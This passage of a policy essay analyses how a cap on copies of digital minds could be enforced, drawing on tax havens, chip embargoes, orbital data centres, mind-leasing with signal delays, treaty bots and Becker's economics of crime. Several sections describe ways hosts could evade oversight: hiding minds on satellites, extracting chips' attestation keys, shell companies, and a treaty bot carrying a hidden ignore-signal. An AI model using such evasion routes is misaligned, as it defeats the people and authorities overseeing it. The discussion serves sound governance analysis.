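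Johannesen and Zucman then used confidential central bank figures to see how depositors responded. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for example, reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11 per cent. But no significant amount returned to France, and French deposits grew in havens that had no treaty with France. Two years after the crackdown began, the total held in havens was the same as before. The havens that had signed the fewest treaties gained deposits at the expense of those that had signed the most. The figures include companies' deposits as well as those of tax evaders, so they do not show exactly how the evaders reacted.

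The treaties had two weaknesses. A government had to name a suspect before it could ask for information, and the United States made only 894 requests in five years, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also meet the target of 12 treaties by signing them with one another, and nearly a third of the 2009 treaties were between havens. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favoured one "big bang" agreement that would cover every haven at once.

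From 2017, more than 100 countries and territories began to exchange bank information automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. Spengel, Stage and a co-author (2018) found that this reduced foreign deposits in havens by 11.9 per cent. Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019), in *Hidden Treasures*, estimated an average reduction of 25 per cent from automatic exchange, much larger than from exchange on request. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, report reductions of 12 to 35 per cent across several studies.

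This time, some of the money returned home. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) found that transfers from havens to Norway rose significantly, and Boas and colleagues cite similar evidence for Denmark. Boas and colleagues also report that money was less likely to return from havens that had adopted the standard but enforced it weakly. Some of the rest moved to the United States, which has not joined. In the five countries with suitable data, the standard may cover up to 70 per cent of households' offshore financial wealth.

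These results suggest that pressure on small havens could help enforce a cap, but that incomplete agreements may fail. A gap in coverage is also more dangerous for a cap than for a tax, because mind files can be copied. Moving a million dollars from Switzerland to Singapore leaves Switzerland with a million less, but a host who sends a mind file to a haven can keep running the original at home while copies multiply in the haven.

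### What a coalition could do about a haven

Countries that enforce the cap could refuse to sell chips to those that don't. With present supply chains, just four countries, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, could together cut off the most advanced chip-making machines, most leading chips and nearly all high-bandwidth memory. But to stop smuggling, they would need help from every country where a smuggler might set up a shell company, as smugglers have done in Malaysia to get round American export controls.

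An embargo would stop the haven's growth long before it reduced the existing population. Suppose that 5 per cent of the haven's chips fail each year and the coalition also withholds spare parts and repairs. After 13 years, just over half would still work:

0.95^13 ≈ 0.51

If a coalition of enforcing countries embargoed accelerators, a country that refuses to enforce the cap could keep its existing machines running longer by taking parts from broken ones. The embargo would also not stop emulations from running slowly on ordinary servers. The coalition could ban sales of those servers too, but that would deprive the country's hospitals and schools of computers.

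Refusing to buy the work of unlicensed minds requires a different kind of coalition, one with a large share of the world's customers, though it does not always have to be very large. Grimmelmann describes how a French court ordered the American company Yahoo to drop auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo had French offices and earned a good deal from French advertising, so it could not easily ignore the order. Similarly, one big economy could fine any company with local offices that hired unlicensed minds, wherever the minds were. It could also forbid its banks to pay the haven's hosts.

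Middlemen are the main weakness of a boycott. A firm in a third country could buy contracts drafted by the haven's lawyers and resell them as the work of its human staff. The coalition could require anyone selling digital labour to prove, by attestation, that a mind with a valid lease did the work, but this requirement wouldn't apply to a seller who claims to employ humans. Tax inspectors might notice a firm with five employees that produces 10,000 contracts a day, but they would be less likely to notice one that doubled its output.

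The coalition would also have to apply the same rule to its own hosts. In 2005, the World Trade Organization upheld a complaint from Antigua and Barbuda that the United States was discriminating against Antiguan online gambling companies. A haven could bring a similar case if the coalition banned the haven's minds while letting unlicensed ones work inside the coalition.

A boycott gives the haven a reason to resist but no reason to cooperate. The coalition could instead offer access to its market in return for inspections and a quota, much as ports admit ships that pass. How generous the quota has to be depends on the coalition's share of the market:

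smallest quota worth accepting = minds whose work the haven could sell worldwide × (1 − coalition's share)

Suppose the haven could sell the work of a million minds if every country bought it. If the coalition makes up 80 per cent of the market and boycotts the haven for defying the cap, the haven can sell the work of only 200,000 minds, so it earns more by accepting any quota above that. If the coalition makes up only half the market, it must offer a quota above 500,000. This assumes that each mind is equally profitable either way and that middlemen do not evade the boycott. If they do, the coalition has to offer a larger quota.

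Inspectors would have to count the instances running in the haven, using the same audits and leases they use at home. A signed treaty would not be enough, because little money returned from tax havens with weak enforcement.

### Havens that make their own chips

A chip embargo is much less effective against a country that can make its own chips. A haven with cheap power can use older, less efficient designs. The coalition could still slow the haven's factories by withholding chip-making machines and spare parts. Otherwise it would have to rely on pressure through the haven's customers, which would work less well because a haven that didn't import chips would need less foreign money.

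A great power would be the hardest case. It could have chips, energy and a large home market, so it would come closest to meeting the conditions for Hanson's prediction. Its digital minds could design weapons and run factories even if the country sold nothing abroad. Sanctions would also hurt the coalition, and some members would probably drop them to keep their trade.

The United States has already been a holdout on bank secrecy. Its law on foreign accounts inspired the Common Reporting Standard, but it never joined the standard and attracted some of the money that left other havens. The threat that persuaded small havens to cooperate within five days has not persuaded the United States to join.

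If a great power refused the cap, the other large countries would probably raise or abandon their own limits, for fear of falling behind economically and militarily. All of these countries would therefore have to agree on the cap before any of them had a large lead. Each would need a quota it preferred to a race without limits, and each would have to let its rivals' inspectors into its data centres, including military ones.

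## Computers in orbit and beyond Earth

A host could also try to escape the cap by moving its computers off the planet. No country owns outer space, and inspectors cannot easily reach a satellite. Several companies already plan large data centres in orbit, mainly because solar panels there can get almost constant sunlight and the companies would not have to wait for a grid connection.

### What has flown and what is planned

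Very little AI hardware has gone to space so far. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the costs and engineering, mentions Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite that carried one H100 chip into orbit in 2025. It also mentions the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a group of 12 Chinese satellites that have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the American company Starcloud has run a version of Google's Gemini on its satellite. As of April, the company planned to launch a second satellite in October with about 8 kilowatts of power, enough for eight minds that need one chip each.

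The announced projects are far larger. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a ground test with a proton beam, one of Google's accelerators survived 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit, although its memory showed irregularities at about three times the expected dose. Two prototype satellites are due in early 2027, and Google has booked a rocket for the project (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Starcloud also plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

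SpaceX has the biggest plan, a constellation called Starmind. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites, conditionally approved up to a million satellites for it. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite operating by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full number by 2040. Notebookcheck reports that the first prototypes should fly in early 2027. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that Nvidia has designed a computing platform for the satellites.

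SpaceX's *Starmind* page gives each satellite an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. That would run about 120 H100-equivalents, enough for 120 one-chip minds or 1,500 virtual friends. One of Hanson's uploads would need 13 satellites:

1,560 ÷ 120 = 13

Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the whole constellation at 120 gigawatts. That much power could run 120 million one-chip minds or about 77,000 uploads.

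An upload spread over 13 satellites would also need fast links between them. Today's commercial laser links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second. Google wants links about a hundred times faster than the best of these, and would fly its satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart to get them. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes keeping the chips on one long satellite and joining them with copper cables. Until something like this flies, orbit will suit emulations much less well than artificial minds that fit on a single satellite.

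Forethought expects orbital computers to provide little of the world's computing before 2030. It calculates that they would cost about the same as data centres on the ground if launch prices fell from roughly $1,500 to $100 a kilogram, a drop that depends almost entirely on SpaceX's new rocket, Starship. If prices fall that far, much of the new capacity built in the 2030s could be in orbit, so a cap that covered only data centres on the ground would soon miss many computers.

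### Whose law applies in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it requires each country to authorise and continually supervise what its companies and citizens do there. The country that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction over it. An American company's orbiting computer is therefore subject to American law, and Congress could apply a cap to it as easily as to a data centre in Texas.

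A host might prefer a more permissive registry, as shipowners do when they choose a flag of convenience. Only a "launching state" may register a satellite, but a country counts as one if it arranges and pays for the launch, even from another country's territory. A copy haven without rockets could therefore buy a launch abroad and register the satellite itself. If several countries qualify, they decide among themselves which one registers it.

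Registering satellites carries a risk that registering ships does not. Under a 1972 convention, every launching state is liable for damage its satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after its nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over the Canadian north in 1978. A small country might hesitate to accept that liability for thousands of heavy satellites. The country that hosts the launch is also liable, which gives it a reason to ask what is on board.

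Jurisdiction may also be of little practical use. Suppose one country registers a satellite, a company in a second country owns it, and a customer in a third sends up the mind file. The registering country has jurisdiction over the satellite but may have no way to arrest the owner or seize the owner's money. Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit such ambiguities. A treaty on the cap would have to specify which of the three countries issues the lease. Otherwise, a host could tell each country that another one is responsible.

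Starmind's approval shows what a satellite regulator looks at now. The terms reported by EconoTimes cover radio frequencies, orbits and deadlines, and objectors raised the risk of collisions and the effect on astronomy. In July, the FCC (2026) removed many of its licensing rules but required satellite operators to share data on where their satellites are. An authority could use that data, but it would need new powers to ask what the satellites compute.

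### What the heat gives away

Nobody can launch a large satellite in secret. Early-warning satellites detect the rocket's exhaust, and radars and telescopes then track whatever the rocket puts into orbit. Forethought calls orbital data centres unusually easy to observe.

A computer in orbit also has to get rid of its heat by radiation, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. An ideal surface at a temperature of T kelvin radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, that is

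5.67 × 10^-8 × 300^4 ≈ 459 watts per square metre

A computer with 1,000 H100-equivalents gives off about one megawatt, so it needs

1,000,000 ÷ 459 ≈ 2,200 square metres

That is a square with sides of 47 metres. The calculation assumes that only one side of the panel radiates and ignores the heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

Forethought's more realistic formula includes both. It gives 633 watts per square metre for a white panel radiating from both sides at 20°C, so a megawatt would need about 1,600 square metres. But the formula treats white paint as absorbing little of the Earth's infrared radiation, which is wrong because a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this adds about 8 per cent to the area. The radiator on a Starmind satellite covers 110 square metres, according to Notebookcheck. An ideal two-sided panel of that size would shed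 120 kilowatts at about 40°C, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other.

A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chips limit how hot it can get. Forethought estimates that the practical limit for the coolant is perhaps 60°C. At that temperature, an ideal two-sided radiator for one megawatt would cover more than 700 square metres. The solar panels would be larger still, covering about 3,700 square metres at 20 per cent efficiency, or about one and a half times the area of those on the International Space Station.

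This makes a large illegal site much harder to hide in orbit than on the ground, where a one-megawatt building can pass for a supermarket. An authority could estimate a satellite's power use from its size and infrared glow, and from that roughly how many chips it could be running. Small numbers of minds would still escape notice. One H100-equivalent needs only about 2 square metres of ideal radiator, and ordinary communications satellites shed far more heat than one such chip produces. According to Forethought, SpaceX's next Starlink satellite has a 50-kilowatt solar array. If a host diverted a tenth of that power, it could run five one-chip minds on a satellite that appeared to be relaying internet traffic.

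Heat from the radiator also doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. A megawatt of computing gives off the same heat whether it runs weather forecasts, 1,000 one-chip minds or 12,500 virtual friends. On the ground, an auditor could enter the building and examine the machines, but nobody routinely visits satellites.

### Inspecting the computer before launch

The authority would therefore have to inspect satellites mostly on the ground. It could record every chip, check that each one can attest to its software, and seal the satellite until launch. Once in orbit, the satellite would keep reporting through attestation, and its minds would run on leases like any others. The authority could also confirm that the right chips were replying, because a signal's round-trip time changes predictably as the satellite passes overhead.

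The main weakness of attestation is that a host can attack its own chips, and orbit also makes this much harder. Forethought notes that satellites have no staff, maintenance visits or USB ports, and that designers could leave out docking ports too. A host that wanted to extract a chip's key would have to do it before the inspection or hide a device on board to do it later. The same isolation would protect lawful minds from thieves, so an authority might reasonably prefer some sensitive minds to run there.

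Owners cannot add or replace chips in orbit without another launch. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, which would leave 62 per cent after five years:

0.91^5 ≈ 0.62

A satellite that escaped inspection would therefore lose capacity steadily. It would also have a short life, since the Starlink satellites on which Forethought bases its cost estimates last about five years. Any mind on board would need a backup and another computer to run on when the satellite burns up.

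Governments already control how much hardware is launched into orbit. Forethought says that US approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for perhaps half a gigawatt of computing. That could run 500,000 one-chip minds or 320 of Hanson's uploads. A government could ban rockets from carrying any computer that an inspector had not sealed. But SpaceX would both launch and host the computers, and it owns an AI laboratory and plans a chip factory with Tesla, so it could supply almost every stage itself. China has its own rockets and would not accept an American veto over what they carry.

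An authority could also monitor the data that orbital computers send to the ground. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a system in which laser links pass data to Starlink satellites, which send it on to authorised ground stations. Monitoring traffic at those stations would not detect a mind that sent no data to the ground.

If a satellite runs more minds than the cap allows, only the registering country clearly has the right to order it to stop, and a foreign authority cannot cut its power. Jamming is unreliable. According to Forethought, Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 disrupted more than 80 per cent of traffic, until SpaceX reduced losses to about 10 per cent in some areas. Anti-satellite weapons would work, but they cost tens of millions of dollars a shot and leave debris that threatens everyone's satellites. They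 would also kill any minds on board that had no backup elsewhere. An authority would usually do better to fine the owner or its customers on the ground.

### Leases on the Moon and Mars

Distance makes it harder to stop a mind quickly. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. The authority has to send each renewal early enough to arrive before the old lease ends. If it decides to stop a mind just after sending a renewal, the mind can keep running for the signal delay plus the full new lease.

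The table shows the result for a lease of one minute.

| Where the mind runs | Signal delay, one way | Longest run after the decision | The same at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | A few milliseconds | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Mars at its nearest | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 23 minutes | 16 days |

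Leases would work on the Moon almost as well as on Earth. On Mars, shortening a lease below about 20 minutes achieves little, because most of the wait is signal travel time. Mars also passes behind the Sun about every 26 months, which disrupts radio contact for around two weeks. A lease long enough to outlast the break would give a mind running about 1,000 times faster than a human 38 years of experience. With shorter leases, every mind on Mars would have to pause during the break, unless a satellite relayed signals around the Sun.

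A separate ledger on Mars would be simpler, and nobody there would have to wait for a signal. The Martian authority might get 10,000 places out of the total and issue its own leases, and Earth would check the accounts later. But Earth would be relying on officials it could not quickly replace, and on reports that a disloyal settlement could falsify.

Mind files would be slow to send. In a 2023 test, a NASA spacecraft transmitted 267 megabits a second by laser from 31 million kilometres away, which is closer than Mars ever comes. At that rate, Hanson's upload would take 43 days to arrive:

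10^15 ÷ (267 × 10^6) ≈ 3.7 million seconds

Settlers would probably carry large files on the ship, where an inspector could list them before departure.

The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to open their stations and equipment on the Moon and Mars, but not in orbit, to representatives of other member countries that grant the same access. Visitors must give reasonable notice, though, and a day's notice is enough for a host to stop a mind and hide the file. A country can also leave the treaty a year after announcing its withdrawal.

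### When settlers make their own chips

A cap is easy to enforce in a settlement that imports all its chips. The chips arrive on a few large spacecraft that everyone can see, and the best launch windows for Mars open only once every 26 months. The authority can count the cargo, and smugglers could not use a shell company in a neighboring country to bring chips in by road.

If a settlement beyond Earth had its own chip factory, the authority would lose its main point of control, the small number of chip makers. The settlement could make chips without the security features and keep them off the register. It could also build computers for other settlements that had agreed to a cap.

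Building such a factory would be extremely difficult. One of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines weighs about 180 tonnes, more than Starship is designed to carry even to low orbit if both stages are reused. The machine also needs parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. But settlers would not need the best chips. Older designs use more power for the same work, but sunlight is plentiful in space. A computer that uses ten times as much power does need ten times as much radiator, which makes it harder for a secretive host to hide.

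Even a large computer is hard to spot far from Earth. A one-megawatt computer gives off about as much heat as a 30-metre asteroid warmed by the Sun at the Earth's distance, and astronomers have found only a small fraction of the nearby asteroids of that size. An authority could follow a suspicious spacecraft from launch, but it could not easily find a computer that settlers had built from local materials. It would do better to station inspectors at the factory where the settlers make their computers, as nuclear inspectors are stationed at plants that handle plutonium. The settlement would have to agree to this.

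Between stars, no authority on Earth could respond in time. The nearest star is 4.25 light years away, so an order to stop a mind would take more than four years to arrive. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have lived through 4,250 years by then. If the settlers broke the cap and doubled their digital population every year, it would have grown about 360-fold before a reply to the first news could reach them:

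2^8.5 ≈ 360

A ship carrying police would take much longer. Whoever enforces the cap would have to leave with the settlers and act without instructions from home.

### Unclaimed resources and treaty bots

The incentive to defect would also be greater in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that the Sun's power output is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity generation. One ten-billionth of that output would run nearly 39 trillion minds, each on one chip. Bostrom and Shulman argue that most future resources and populations will be in space, even counting only the solar system, so existing borders and property rights cannot provide a stable settlement.

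Bostrom and Shulman think rivals may be more likely to race for growth than to attack one another right away. A society that won the race could later coerce the others easily. A cap on copying would slow any country that obeyed it, so each country would have to trust that its rivals were not secretly copying minds elsewhere. They recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty to reduce conflict over resources and unsafe AI development in pursuit of them. They do not draft the supplement, but a version that supported a cap might divide the permitted number of minds in space among countries and require inspections before launch and at any chip factory off Earth.

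Such an agreement still needs enforcement where inspectors from Earth cannot provide it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties build to carry out an agreement and that stay committed to it. An exact copy of the approved bot could travel on every ship. On a settlement, it might keep the ledger of leases, inspect the chip factory and control part of the power supply. Unlike a simple program, it could also judge cases that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes a bot would need at least human-level general intelligence.

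The parties have to trust the bot before it leaves. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for rivals to build one:

- The rivals build it together and make it transparent to both. This fails if either side cannot detect a hidden flaw that the other has planted, such as a signal that makes the bot ignore some of the minds it should count.
- The less skilled side designs the bot, and the more skilled side inspects it and accepts it. This fails if the less skilled side cannot design a bot that is capable enough.

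Both methods therefore work best between rivals of similar ability. Once one side is far ahead, the other may be unable to check the leader's work or to build an adequate bot alone. This is another reason to agree on a cap before anyone has a large lead. Bostrom and Shulman add that a country may find it easier to build a bot for its own use, because it can rely on people it already trusts. That bot could keep the country's settlers within the cap, but rivals would have no particular reason to believe the bot's reports.

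Even a trustworthy bot would be vulnerable, because the settlers would maintain its computer and might replace it with an altered copy. It would therefore need copies of itself at several protected sites, which could check on one another. The treaty would also have to reserve places for these copies under the cap.

A bot that resisted every attempt to alter it would also preserve any mistake in the treaty. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. A cap that seemed sensible on a crowded Earth might be pointless in an uninhabited star system. The parties could let the bot accept amendments they had all signed, but settlers there who asked Earth for an amendment would wait at least eight and a half years for the answer.

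## The illegal market in unlicensed copies

Settlers far from Earth could ignore a cap because nobody can reach them. Hosts on Earth would also have a reason to break it, because a cap that keeps digital workers scarce keeps their pay above what they cost to run. Anyone who secretly runs one more copy can keep the difference.

### What an extra copy earns

*Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that if an emulated worker costs $10 a year to run and the market pays $100, many people will be tempted to copy workers into secret computers against their will and torture them into working. The argument comes from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. Enslaving workers is pointless when their free wage barely covers their food, clothing and housing, and by 1300, when Europe was crowded and poor, serfdom there had withered away. In sixteenth-century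 Russia, gunpowder opened the steppes to settlement. Land became plentiful and labour became scarce, as digital labour would be under a legal cap, so landowners tied peasants down instead of bidding for them.

Hanson told io9 that the further a minimum wage rises above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesses will evade it with hidden copies, and that draconian enforcement might be necessary. The same applies to a cap. Shutting down illegal copies even makes the problem worse, because pay rises for the ones the authority missed.

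Law-abiding hosts also have to compete with hosts that cheat. *Rules*, the law chapter of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, warns that when enforcement is too weak, competition selects for cheating as well as for honest success. A firm that hires unlicensed copies of digital lawyers at a discount can underbid a firm that obeys the cap, until the honest firm starts cheating too or goes out of business.

### How large the penalty must be

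Economists usually analyse this problem with a model from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. It assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. If an offender's income is Y, the chance of conviction is p and the penalty is worth f in money, the offender's expected utility is

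p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a host that cares only about the average result, the law deters a violation when

p × f > gain

Suppose that a digital worker earns $50,000 a year under the cap and costs $5,000 to run, so the host gains $45,000 from an illegal copy. If the authority has a 1 per cent chance of catching the host in any year, the penalty must exceed

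45,000 ÷ 0.01 = $4.5 million

The table shows how this changes with the worker's pay and the chance of detection.

| Yearly chance of detection | Pay of $20,000 | Pay of $50,000 | Pay of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | $15 million | $45 million | $95 million |
| 1 per cent | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $9.5 million |
| 10 per cent | $150,000 | $450,000 | $950,000 |
| 50 per cent | $30,000 | $90,000 | $190,000 |

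These penalties are for one copy. A host with a hundred illegal copies gains $4.5 million a year, so if a single raid would expose them all, the total penalty has to exceed $450 million. The law should therefore set the penalty per copy, not per host.

A 1 per cent chance of detection is not an especially pessimistic assumption. At a registered site with 100,000 accelerators, an auditor would need about a thousand random checks a year to have that chance of finding one mind running on a single chip. A mind in an unregistered building might be even harder to find. Higher penalties will also make hosts harder to catch, because suppliers of illegal goods spend more on avoiding capture as the punishment increases (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, *The Market for Illegal Goods*, 2006). The penalty then has to rise again to make up for the lower chance of detection.

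In the simple test, a 10 per cent chance of a $450,000 fine deters as well as a 1 per cent chance of $4.5 million. Real offenders seem to care more about the chance of getting caught. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this means the offenders like taking risks. If hosts are similar, an authority would do better to inspect more than to raise its fines. But inspectors cost money, which harsh penalties appear to save. Becker thinks this may explain why Britain and America once punished the few criminals they caught so severely.

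If detection were certain, Becker's ideal fine would equal the harm an offence causes plus the cost of catching the offender. Anyone who gained more than that could keep offending and pay the fine, so a cap enforced this way would in effect be a tax on extra copies. An authority that wants to hold the number of minds fixed has to set the penalty above the gain, even if the gain is larger than the harm.

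### Hosts that cannot pay

A fine of $4.5 million does not frighten a host that owns $500,000. The most it can lose is what it has, and a 1 per cent chance of losing that costs it only $5,000 a year on average, against a gain of $45,000. However large the fine on paper, it deters this host only if the chance of detection exceeds

45,000 ÷ 500,000 = 9 per cent

Becker and colleagues call such offenders "judgment proof", a legal term. A rich host can make itself judgment proof by putting each illegal copy in a separate company with no other assets, much as shipowners put each ship in its own company.

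Becker prefers fines wherever offenders can pay them, because a fine only transfers money, whereas prison uses up buildings, guards and the prisoner's time. When the harm exceeds what offenders own, he accepts that the law has to add prison or some other punishment. Prison would deter many human hosts, provided the authority can find the person behind the company and that person lives where it can make arrests.

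The authority can also confiscate the computers. This penalty suits emulations, because a host running one of Hanson's uploads needs more than a thousand accelerators and could lose them all. It is a much weaker threat to a host whose illegal minds share one server. If the chips are rented, their owner bears the loss and so has a reason to check what customers run.

### Copies that do not fear punishment

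When the offender is itself a digital mind, even prison may not deter it, because some minds may be willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. Hanson gives a reason to expect such minds to become common. Some uploads will accept a venture in which a copy will probably run out of money and lose its body, because they regard the loss as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening. These uploads can take profitable chances that others refuse, so they leave more copies. If one of them were deleted, it would lose only its memories since the last backup.

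That leaves fines on the whole family of copies, which Hanson suggested. He also expects evolution to make uploads roughly indifferent to risk over the long run, so Becker's simple test should fit them well. Suppose a family runs 1,000 illegal copies, each with a separate 1 per cent chance of detection. It gains $45 million a year and expects to lose ten copies. A fine of $4.5 million per detected copy would cancel the gain on average. At $4 million per copy, the expected fines total only $40 million, so the family keeps copying and treats them as a business expense.

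The family also has to own something the authority can seize. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an organisation of selfless members spread over several countries could survive whatever one state did to it. An authority might do better to withhold something the family needs. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse any upload whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted on a loan. An authority could likewise refuse new leases to a family until it had paid its fines. This would be hard on a copy that split off years ago and has had no contact with the offender since.

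### What Prohibition did to drinking

The United States banned the production, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. It did not ban drinking them, and it allowed some production for medical, religious and home use. Nobody recorded how much people drank illegally, so economists have had to infer it.

In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Drinking was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban. On these figures, the ban worked well while the illegal trade was getting organised and much less well afterwards. If a cap on digital minds did no better, a society whose market would support 100 million minds would end up with 60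 or 70 million, however few the law allowed.

Later estimates of the size of the effect differ. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that it was modest and that the ban may even have increased drinking. The effect may have been modest because evading the law cost bootleggers so little that prices hardly rose. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the national ban reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10 to 20 per cent. Cirrhosis is an imperfect guide to drinking because it can take years or decades to develop.

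Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, think the ban did more than most people now believe. They cite estimates that it raised alcohol prices at least fivefold, which contradicts Miron's suggestion. They also report that alcohol consumption in 1934, the first year after repeal, was 37 per cent of its 1910 peak and did not pass that peak until the 1970s. The Great Depression may explain part of the drop, although sales of cigarettes, which stayed legal, fell by only about 15 per cent between 1929 and 1933. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* also stresses that drinking stayed lower for a long time, and adds that organised crime flourished under the ban but existed before it.

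A cap on digital minds might have a lasting effect, as Prohibition did, if businesses got used to doing without extra copies. But Prohibition followed a century of campaigning against drink, and many Americans supported it out of conviction. A cap would have to build that kind of support.

### How demand sets the cost of enforcement

If prices really rose fivefold while drinking fell by only a third, drinkers were not very sensitive to price. Economists measure this sensitivity by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. Becker, Murphy and Grossman put the elasticity for illegal drugs at around −0.5, though the estimates vary widely. When police action raises the price by 10 per cent, people buy about 5 per cent less and spend about 5 per cent more in total. In general,

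change in spending ≈ (1 + elasticity) × change in price

with both changes in per cent. In a competitive market, sellers' revenue just covers their costs, including the cost of evading the police. With inelastic demand, meaning an elasticity between 0 and −1, tougher enforcement therefore draws more resources into the illegal trade even as consumption falls. The sellers who escape capture also make more money. Becker and colleagues calculate that at −0.5, a drug war can be worthwhile only if drug use harms society by more than twice what it is worth to the users.

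Nobody knows the price elasticity of demand for digital labour. Demand may be much more elastic than it is for drugs, because cheap digital lawyers could replace human ones and take on work that nobody now pays for. If the elasticity were −2, a 10 per cent rise in price would reduce total spending by about 10 per cent, so enforcement that raised prices would reduce the illegal market's revenue as well as the number of unlicensed copies.

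But elastic demand also makes a leak larger. Suppose that hiding an illegal copy and risking the penalty cost a host $25,000 a year, on top of the $5,000 for running it. As long as pay is above $30,000, it is profitable to add illegal copies, and each one pushes pay down a little. If the elasticity stays constant and hidden hardware is plentiful, the total number of minds grows from the cap to

(50,000 ÷ 30,000)^0.5 ≈ 1.3 times the cap

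at an elasticity of −0.5, but to

(50,000 ÷ 30,000)^2 ≈ 2.8 times the cap

at −2. The strength of enforcement therefore determines how tight a cap can be. An authority that can make evasion cost only $25,000 a year cannot hold a cap that keeps pay $45,000 above running costs.

Becker and colleagues argue that a tax works better than a ban here. If evasion costs $25,000, a tax slightly below that makes it cheaper to run a mind legally. The population would be about the same as under the leaky cap, but all the minds would be legal, and the state would collect the tax. The authority would still have to threaten tax evaders as seriously as it now threatens illegal hosts, though it would have few to catch. But a tax does not fix the number of minds, so the population would grow with demand unless the legislature kept raising the rate.

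### How minds differ from alcohol and drugs

A buyer who gets a cheap contract has no more reason to complain to the police than a drinker did during Prohibition. Becker and colleagues note that most legal brewers left the trade when Prohibition began, and that people who were better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Hosts that specialise in hiding would probably replace the companies that now host AI models in the same way.

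Someone who runs unlicensed copies needs to obtain a mind file only once, whereas a bootlegger needed grain or industrial alcohol for every batch and had to deliver the liquor. The operator may not even have to steal the file, since Hanson expects some emulations to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy. Unlike seizing a shipment of whisky, seizing a mind file removes nothing from the market if the operator kept a backup. The product is also harder to recognise as illegal than a bottle of whisky, because a contract drafted by an unlicensed copy working as a lawyer looks like any other.

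Computing power is the only input that has to be smuggled, and the host needs it for as long as the mind runs. If a registry covers new chips and stops smugglers from diverting them, illegal hosts must compete for a limited stock of hidden hardware. Becker and colleagues show that raising suppliers' costs does little to reduce output when supply hardly responds to price. A larger fine might cost each hidden host another $10,000 a year, but a host that gains $45,000 would keep operating at a lower profit. In that case, money spent on finding chips would reduce the number of illegal minds more than harsher sentences would.

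Becker and colleagues also advise police to focus on small, weak suppliers, because these are the easiest to drive out of business, while pursuing the most efficient ones mainly reduces their profits. This makes sense if the only aim is to reduce drug sales, but it is poor advice for an authority that also wants to rescue minds, since the largest illegal host may hold the most victims.

### Stolen copies and forced labour

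Unlike smuggled whisky or cocaine, an illegal copy may suffer, which is why Bostrom and Shulman liken the piracy of minds to kidnapping. A thief could force a stolen copy to work in a hidden computer. Hanson told io9 that a thief could also torture the copy to extract the original's secrets, or make it compete with the original for work. A believable threat to do so could give the thief great power over the original. Hanson notes in his essay that torturing an upload need not leave direct physical evidence. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest a service for digital minds like child protection services, with authority to inspect private computers.

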